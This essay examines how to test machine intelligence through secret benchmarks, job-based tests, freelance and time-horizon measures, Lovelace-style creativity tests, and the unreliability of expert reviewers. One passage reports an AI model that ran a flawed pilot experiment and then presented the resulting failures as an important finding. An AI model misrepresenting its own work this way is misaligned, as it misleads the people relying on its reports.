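When a machine beats a test, the easiest explanation to check is that it had already seen the answers. Testers can rule this out by writing new questions and keeping them secret, as ARC Prize and Chandra and colleagues did. Mathematicians have done the same in First Proof, a project that sets research problems with unpublished solutions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the project's second batch right in June 2026. People have to read and judge the proofs, which takes much longer than comparing numbers.

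Chandra and colleagues also tested the models without web access. Astra's score fell from 49 to 46 and Opus's stayed at 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. The models had evidently memorised much of the literature. This seems fair, because physicists memorise formulas too and none of the papers contained the final answers. But the memorisation matters a good deal under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts everything a system already knows as a prior.

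Testing a system on new questions doesn't rule out narrow training. The Winograd systems of 2019 would probably have done well on new schemas, because they had practised on thousands of others. To detect narrow training, testers have to change the task and see whether the system can still do it. Small changes are often enough. In all four attempts at one physics problem in the Yale audit, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out three quantities (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves, which answered a slightly different and perhaps more familiar question.

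A high score is better evidence of general intelligence when the same system can also do other kinds of tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, Chen's program scored 91% and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85%. Chen built the program for these puzzles, so its score is mostly evidence about the puzzles. Deep Think is a general model that can also write software and do mathematics, so its score is better evidence of general intelligence, although its makers may have included ARC-like puzzles in its training. Astra's results are stronger evidence still. The same model learned unfamiliar games faster than people and solved unpublished physics problems, and it is hard to think of a shortcut that would help with both.

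On this evidence, the Winograd challenge was beaten by methods that had little use beyond it, while the more recent results reflect a real and fairly general gain in ability. But those results still concern problems that someone else chose and that have a definite answer. Ansari and colleagues also gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas, and will have to find a way to score them.

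## Can doing a person's job serve as the test?

A test based on paid work can include tasks that have no single right answer, because such work is rarely checked against an answer key. Instead, a client or employer judges whether the result is acceptable. The test also doesn't have to make the machine pretend to be human, a requirement Hayes and Ford criticized, because a machine can prepare a tax return without posing as an accountant.

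### From seeming human to doing what people do

Stevan Harnad's "Total Turing Test" adds a robot body to the typed conversation. An observer must still be unable to tell the robot's behaviour from a person's. Harnad had in mind a capacity that would last a lifetime, not a trick that works for one session. No examiner could test everything people can do, and later proposals cover less.

In 2003 Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that apply specialists' knowledge, proposed a test of expertise that required neither a body nor small talk. A computer competes with a leading practitioner in each of three fields of science, engineering or medicine. Another leading specialist in each field, who cannot see the players, sets them problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The computer succeeds if at least one judge cannot reliably tell it from the human. Such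 judges would be hard to win over with charm, but a machine could pass by knowing only one field, such as astrophysics.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford University, proposed replacing imitation with an "employment test". Machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Nilsson argued that engineers should raise this fraction by building general systems that could learn a job from a teacher, as a new employee does, rather than by writing a separate program for each job.

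Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, chose a more ordinary task, which others have since adopted as the "coffee test". A robot must enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The unfamiliar house makes this difficult, since an engineer could program all of these steps for a kitchen whose layout is known.

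Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" that uses money as the score. According to *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023), an AI system gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by thinking of a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and selling the product. The result is easy to check, but it depends heavily on luck. If a bad system had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies would succeed. Failure would also mean little, because most capable people would fail too.

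Suleyman expected a machine to pass his test by about mid-2025. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, described a smaller attempt in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had submitted it. But he stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would charge people for something poor. He thinks AI probably can't yet run a business consistently on its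 own. Suleyman's test would raise the same worry every time it was run, because it also involves real customers.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng combined Nilsson's interest in work with Turing's interrogator, who could ask about anything. A judge designs several days of remote work for a candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional. The candidate has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. A machine passes this "Turing-AGI Test" if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The candidate doesn't know the job beforehand, so developers can't tune a model to it as they can to a published benchmark.

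Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a few days of call-centre work would test very little of that. Like Dennett's defence of open conversation, his test relies on the machine not knowing in advance what it will be asked to do. A machine that can handle whatever job the judge picks can probably handle many others. This inference is safer the more jobs the judges try, but Ng does not say how many they should try. Each job takes days of a judge's time and needs a professional for comparison, so a contest could probably include only a few.

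### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to Nilsson's fraction. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps.

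An AI agent, a model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what the paid professional delivered and consider whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, with no credit for nearly finished projects.

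In the table below, the figures up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the later ones come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column converts the rates into numbers of projects.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
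| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each | About 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Better models are one reason, and another is that the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stronger supporting software than earlier models had. In 2025, many agents failed for basic reasons. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of failed projects were incomplete, for instance because a video was far too short, and 46% were of poor quality.

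A rate of 41.3% doesn't mean the model could replace 41.3% of freelancers, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, such as tutoring or project management. A human freelancer would probably score below 100% too. If a second freelancer did all 240 projects, evaluators would presumably prefer the original freelancer's work on some of them. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how far 41.3% is from an ordinary professional's score.

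### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures work by how long it takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. The estimate takes three steps, which foxphilip sets out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*:

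1. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task.
2. They give the same tasks to a model and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time rises.
3. They find the human time at which this chance is 50%.

The curve in the second step has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of eight hours and a b of 1 would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, so someone who needed 80% reliability could trust it only with tasks up to a quarter as long as its horizon.

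*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is over three working days for a person, although the model may need much less time. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The rate of growth is more certain than the number of hours. Timing people on long tasks is slow, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all off by as much as individual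 people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

The time a task takes people is also an inconsistent measure of how hard it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for the machines than tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore required much less improvement than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

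A task with a checkable answer may also be a poor sample of what a person does in 27 hours at work. METR therefore tried some tasks that call for judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

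The technology writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that there is an enormous gap between how AI models perform on benchmarks and how they perform in everyday work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports his finding that the tasks models complete 80% of the time take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Based on the models' benchmark scores, those tasks would be expected to be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

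These ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, not from METR's own tests of those models. Employees may also make vague or impossible requests, which METR would never put in a test. But OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks, which is good reason to think the gap is real. If vague requests account for much of the gap, that also counts against the benchmarks, because most jobs involve dealing with vague requests.

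### An organisation tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It had the advantage of knowing exactly what it expects from an employee. Graders used a rubric, a checklist of what good work should contain, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model's work met every item.

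Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models had met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the rubric and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

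An average of 82% is compatible with no passes because a single serious fault can spoil a piece of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the previous round, in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a staff designer made a simple one.

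Models passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch picks them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now automates part of that work. ARC Prize also looks for tasks that machines fail. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models could go on failing every remaining task while doing more and more of its work. To measure Nilsson's fraction, Epoch would have to keep counting the tasks that models can do.

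### Work with the hands

None of these measurements tests physical work, which is a large part of what people do for pay. A model could do very well on all of them and still be unable to do many of the jobs in Nilsson's test. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations in testing before its release. That doesn't show that a robot running the model could pass Wozniak's test, which would require it to search a stranger's cupboards.

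### What a job leaves out, and what it lets in

Most jobs include at least one task that a given machine cannot do. If every job consisted of ten tasks and a machine could do nine of them in each, it could do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. Nilsson's test would give it zero, although employers could rearrange the work so that one person did the remaining task from each of ten jobs. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he notes that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

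The score also depends on which jobs are in the sample, so anyone claiming that a machine can do "most jobs" needs to list the jobs. OpenAI chose the fields in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, by their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, because AI will affect some fields far more than others. Their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, law and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark, ahead of Fable 5.2, which had beaten Astra by 17 points on Epoch's tasks.

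People still have to judge the work even when there is no interrogator. A client may miss the faults in a report, just as interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for a human. GPT-6 Astra's account of its failed pilot might have satisfied someone who didn't check why so many answers were missing. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index are better placed to find faults because they can open the files and compare the machine's work with a professional's. But this check requires a person to have already done the work, and it helps less when faults take years to appear, as with a badly designed roof or an unwise contract.

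A client who writes a brief and agrees a price has already done part of the job by noticing a problem, deciding that it is worth paying to solve and describing what a solution should look like. A freelancer can start work from that brief, while an employee often has to find out what is needed, sometimes from people who disagree. The projects and tasks that are easiest to collect for a test leave out much of this work. Epoch's results suggest that the omission matters, since the models it tested did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that called for judgement.

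A different objection is that a machine can succeed at a job without being intelligent. Power looms took over weavers' work without anyone supposing that looms could think, and a dishwasher gets plates clean by a method no person would use. In principle, engineers could automate most present-day jobs one at a time with thousands of narrow machines. Nilsson's fraction would then be high even though no single machine had general ability. Block similarly argued that good output in the Turing test doesn't show how a machine produced it.

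Nilsson's demand for a system that can be taught largely answers this objection, but the fraction of jobs done doesn't show whether a system can be taught. Ng's test does better, because a single candidate has to learn an unannounced job during the test. Its training period also brings it closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's trial fall between Nilsson's measure and Ng's test. They use the same model for very different kinds of work, which rules out a collection of single-purpose machines like looms, but they don't measure how quickly the model can learn a new trade.

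One can reply that none of this matters much, because people care whether machines can replace them at work, not whether the machines deserve to be called intelligent. Ng takes roughly this view, writing that a main goal of AI development is to do economically useful work, not to fool judges. That seems right for someone choosing a career or a government planning for unemployment, since a translator who loses her clients to a program is just as badly off whether or not the program understands anything.

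But this reply changes the question, much as Turing did when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a game. It also makes the answer depend on things other than ability. Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, so an employer may keep a person because the machine costs more. The law may require a human signature, or customers may prefer to deal with a person. Nilsson's criterion avoids this problem because it counts the jobs that machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. Statistics on employment or company profits don't show that number, so someone still has to give machines the work and judge the results.

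## What makes a task open-ended, and why is it hard to turn into a test?

A client's brief or an exam question gives a machine instructions. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace thought that a machine could never go beyond its instructions. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote in a note reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012) that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow an analysis but not anticipate new truths.

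Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace had no evidence of what later machines might do. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate things. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own "original work" is not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching. He also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to credit such surprises to his own mind, but replied that one could say the same of surprises from a person or a book.

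However, it is easy to make a machine that surprises people. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. The program could keep surprising people for years, but nobody would call its numbers original work.

### An output that its designer cannot explain

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) complained that Turing's game encourages programmers to trick people and that his reply to Lovelace relied on a superficial kind of surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing by pointing out that people originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. Turing's game already tests for this ability, which Descartes thought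 no machine could have.

Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted a stricter standard. An artificial agent passes their "Lovelace test" if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does so through processes that it can repeat, and not because of a hardware fluke.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

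An LLM seems to pass this test trivially, because its developers cannot trace how billions of parameters led to a particular sentence, even a dull one. If we accept a rougher explanation, such as that the model learned from text which words are likely to come next, nothing passes. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable, because anyone who can build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection is that the test doesn't specify a level of explanation. At a rough enough level, people fail too, since they also take in information, process it and produce something.

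The third condition therefore depends on how well people understand a machine, not on how original the machine is. If researchers learned tomorrow how to explain an LLM's sentences in detail, a model that passed today would fail without having changed.

In an interview for Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord granted that opaque systems meet one of his conditions, but he refused to count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with moves that experts found astonishing. Go has a definite best strategy, he argued, and a simple search would find it given enough time. Nobody has such a procedure for writing a novel. A novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, he said, once he had checked that the machine had not stored any of it beforehand. Excluding tasks for which we know a procedure is reasonable, but someone would then have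 to decide which novels are of the right sort, and the three conditions don't help with that decision.

### Stories made to order

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, dropped the condition about explanation. His Lovelace 2.0 test works as follows:

1. A human evaluator chooses something for the agent to make, such as a story, poem or painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language.
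2. A referee who knows the art form can veto a request that would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The agent makes the thing.
4. The evaluator decides whether it is of the right type and meets every constraint. It doesn't have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person's work.

To score an agent, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the agent fails. In a version of Riedl's own example, the first request might be for a story in which a boy loves a girl. In the second round aliens must also abduct him, in the third the girl must save the world, and in the fourth a talking cat must help her. Suppose the agent first fails in round five, when the cat must also be lying throughout, and that with two other evaluators it first fails in rounds three and seven. Riedl's formula averages the rounds of first failure, giving (5 + 3 + 7) / 3 = 5. He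 describes the result as the average number of challenges passed, but that average is 4, because the agent passes one fewer round than the round it fails in.

The constraints make copying difficult, because the agent is unlikely to find a ready-made story that meets all of them. They serve a similar purpose to the follow-up questions in Turing's game. But adding a cat is much easier than making the story funny, and Riedl accepts that measuring the difficulty of constraints needs more work. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that the test requires "massive human intervention".

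Riedl set no pass mark, but *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) interprets the standard as responding to the constraints at least as well as an average person would. The referee's veto keeps the test at that level, so it cannot distinguish a competent amateur from Tolstoy. If an agent never fails, its score depends only on how long the evaluators are willing to keep testing it.

### Novel and learnable

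*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness mathematically, using a system that produces a series of outputs and an observer who tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The two conditions are:

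- Novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The first means that something harder to predict is always still to come. The second means that seeing more of the earlier outputs always helps with the later ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another laboratory's papers. With invented numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

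| Papers read so far | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The errors rise along each row, so the papers are getting more surprising. They fall down each column, so the student is learning.

Noise does not meet this definition. Someone watching random static on a television soon learns how the static is distributed, and nothing more surprising follows. If the television is repeatedly switched to arbitrary new patterns, the observer keeps being surprised, but the old patterns don't help predict the next one. Turing's number program would fail for a similar reason, at least for anyone who could not work out its rule.

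Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could improve by studying them. They argued that an LLM trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended for an observer who can model that text, although it might become so if it could check its ideas against an outside measure.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect way to play Go would find nothing new in AlphaGo, while an average player would eventually stop learning from it because its play had become too strange. The observer also has to decide what to predict, and this choice is how the definition accounts for what is interesting. The student, for example, wants to predict a paper's method and doesn't care about its font.

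The definition is also hard to use as a test. No finite series of outputs can prove or disprove novelty, since a more surprising one might come next. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for open-endedness over a limited period. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world, was open-ended for about a month of training, after which it showed little that was new.

Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, proposes a pass-or-fail test of whether a system can produce new knowledge. He distinguishes functional information, which enables a system to do something, from information that it holds but cannot use. In his example, Turing knew how the German Enigma cipher machine worked and had plenty of encrypted messages. He realised that certain phrases, such as those in weather reports, recurred in the messages, and used this to break the code faster. Mappouras considers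 a system generally intelligent if it can convert unusable information into functional information with no outside help except being told whether it has succeeded. He considers passing any one such test sufficient.

This threshold is too low. A program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes on a lock, save the one that works, and then open the lock every time. The right code was in its data from the start, but the program couldn't use it until it had tried it, so on a literal reading the program has general intelligence. The test is also hard to apply to an LLM, because the tester has to know that the model could not already use the information, and few people can be sure what a model has learned from trillions of words.

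### Answer keys, judges and checkers

A task is open-ended if nobody can list its good answers in advance. One example is asking a machine to tell us something new and worth knowing about prime numbers. Such tasks are hard to turn into tests because a test needs a rule for deciding which answers pass.

We could narrow the task until it has an answer key, for example by asking how many primes there are below a million. The answer is 78,498, so anyone can mark the machine's response. But the machine no longer has to find a question worth asking, which was much of what we wanted to test. Chandra and colleagues narrowed their physics problems less severely, by asking for numerical answers.

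We could keep the original task and ask mathematicians to judge the answers. This takes up their time, and the result depends on which mathematicians we ask. They also have to understand an answer before they can judge it, so they may be of little use if the machine gets far ahead of them, as the average Go player would be in judging AlphaGo's moves.

Or we could have the machine write each theorem and its proof in a formal language, and have a program check every step. This takes little effort and is very reliable, but it only establishes that the theorem is true. A machine could pass by printing endless sums such as 1,000,003 + 7 = 1,000,010, which would all be worthless even though most would be new. Hughes and colleagues worry about a subtler version of this, in which an open-ended system exploring mathematics gets lost in obscure theorems. We could add a formula for how interesting a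 theorem is, but the machine might then learn to satisfy the formula without finding anything interesting.

A test can combine these methods. A checker can throw out the false theorems so that mathematicians only have to decide which of the rest matter. That saves them a lot of work, but it leaves them with the question they are most likely to disagree on.

### How much do expert judges disagree?

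NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has measured this twice. Both times, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees, each normally with at least three reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021.

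| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, but mainly because both rejected most of them. The last row shows that when one committee accepted a paper, the other was about as likely to reject it as to accept it. If the committees had selected papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate, the other committee would have rejected about 77% of those papers. The reviewers therefore did much better than a lottery, but not well enough for anyone to rely on a single verdict.

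The two committees agreed least about the best work, which is the kind a test of originality would be meant to identify. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

Many of the disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers about the disagreements. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

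A machine that can try repeatedly would benefit from this inconsistency. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If a machine submitted ten papers of the same quality as a random sample of these rejected papers, it would have an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' individual opinions. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency or strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of leniency, the variation in scores came almost equally from shared quality (1.28) and personal opinion (1.27).

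Larger panels would reduce the effect of personal opinion. The two committees' average scores in 2014 had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each panel would need about 22 reviewers instead of three to raise the correlation to 0.9, by the standard formula for averaging ratings. But judges who agree may still be wrong. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that scored papers only by counting their references would agree with each other but choose badly.

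They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a panel's ranking of work that is already competent.

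### The case of mathematical proof

Some open-ended tasks, such as proving a theorem, seem easy to test. Nobody can list in advance every proof that there are infinitely many primes, and mathematicians have found many since Euclid gave his more than two thousand years ago. But a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify any of them, including a new one, once someone has written it in the program's language. AI systems passed this kind of test in 2026 by producing computer-checked proofs of famous open problems.

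The lack of an answer key therefore doesn't by itself make a task hard to test. We have to ask separately whether a task is open in its answers and whether it is also open in its grading:

| Task | Can anyone list the good answers in advance? | Can a fixed rule grade them? |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many primes there are below a million | Yes | Yes |
| Prove that there are infinitely many primes | No | Yes |
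| Accept or reject this research paper | Yes | No |
| Find something new and worth knowing about primes | No | No |

Open grading makes these tasks hard to turn into tests. The NeurIPS committees could only accept or reject each paper, and they still often disagreed. A proof is easy to grade, even when finding it takes great ingenuity. There are countless possible delivery routes through a hundred towns, but anyone can measure whether one is shorter than another.

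Even a proof depends on some human judgement, most of which comes before the test. Someone has to translate the problem into the checker's language correctly, or the machine may prove the wrong statement. Someone also has to choose the problem. A proof of a famous conjecture impresses us, while the answer to a new sum doesn't, because mathematicians had already decided the conjecture was important, often after working on it for decades. A proof checker can therefore test whether a machine can solve problems that people have chosen, but not whether it would choose good ones itself, which is also part of a mathematician's work.

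### Don't people examine open-ended work all the time?

Testing is possible even when grading is open. For example, universities award doctorates for original research, juries reach verdicts on cases unlike any before, and journals decide which papers to publish.

The objection does show that people can examine open-ended work. The NeurIPS committees did better than chance and were fairly good at recognising weak papers. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which should do better still because examiners can follow up on a candidate's answers.

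But these institutions work partly because they don't rely on one verdict. A supervisor has usually watched a doctoral student work for years before the examination, and courts allow appeals. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good publications, so for many authors the first verdict only delayed publication. A jury's verdict also settles a case because the law gives it that authority, even if another jury would have disagreed. Someone measuring a machine's ability cannot settle the question by authority.

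Examiners can also assume that a human candidate has many abilities, such as being able to plan a journey. The Winograd challenge showed that they can't assume the same of a machine, so they would have to examine far more of what it does.

They would also have to do it again for every new model. In 2021, NeurIPS needed more than 8,000 reviewers and four months to review about 9,100 papers. Developers can run a benchmark with an answer key in an afternoon, which is a large part of why they use benchmarks so much.

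People can therefore test open-ended work, but only slowly, at great expense and with a wide margin of error. That may be good enough for deciding whether a machine's research is worth reading, but it is less satisfactory when a lot depends on exactly where the threshold is. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide. If the NeurIPS results are any guide, a second panel could easily reach the opposite verdict on the same borderline system.

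## Can machines produce new ideas, and can anyone score them?

A research idea is about the smallest piece of open-ended work that experts can grade. An expert can read one in minutes, so a study can collect several opinions on each. Researchers have compared ideas from machines and people this way, then carried out some of the ideas to check the opinions.

### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

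In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University reported the first large comparison of research ideas from humans and LLMs. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write ideas and to review a mixture of human and LLM ideas without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel (p < 0.05) and slightly less feasible than the human ones.

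The LLM's entries were selected from a much larger pool of ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and removed the duplicates. It then ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess that pairs competitors with similar records.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either an expert or an LLM. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows how the average scores, on scales from 1 to 10, changed between the idea's description and the finished paper.

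| Measure | LLM ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

On effectiveness, meaning how well the proposed method works, the LLM's ideas scored 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83 before anyone tried them. After people had tried them, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The LLM's clear lead had disappeared, but the experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, because the second difference is not statistically significant.

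Scores might change because reviewers of a paper can see results that reviewers of a description have to guess, but that doesn't explain why the LLM's scores fell so much more. The tournament may be part of the reason. It selected the LLM's ideas from thousands by how good they looked in writing, so if the ranking program and the human reviewers were impressed by the same things, the winners were likely to disappoint. Nobody had picked the human ideas from such a large pool. Experts may also know from experience which kinds of method tend to fail, and leave them out without saying so.

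The fall in novelty scores is odder, since poor results don't make a method less new. Perhaps reviewers who could see the working system realised that the method was familiar despite its unusual description.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these experiments don't show how a current LLM would compare with experts. They are still a good reason to distrust scores based on descriptions of ideas. The reviewers overrated the LLM's ideas by nearly two points on effectiveness but scored the human ideas almost exactly right on average. This error is worse than ordinary disagreement between reviewers because it depends on who wrote the idea, so a larger panel would not remove it.

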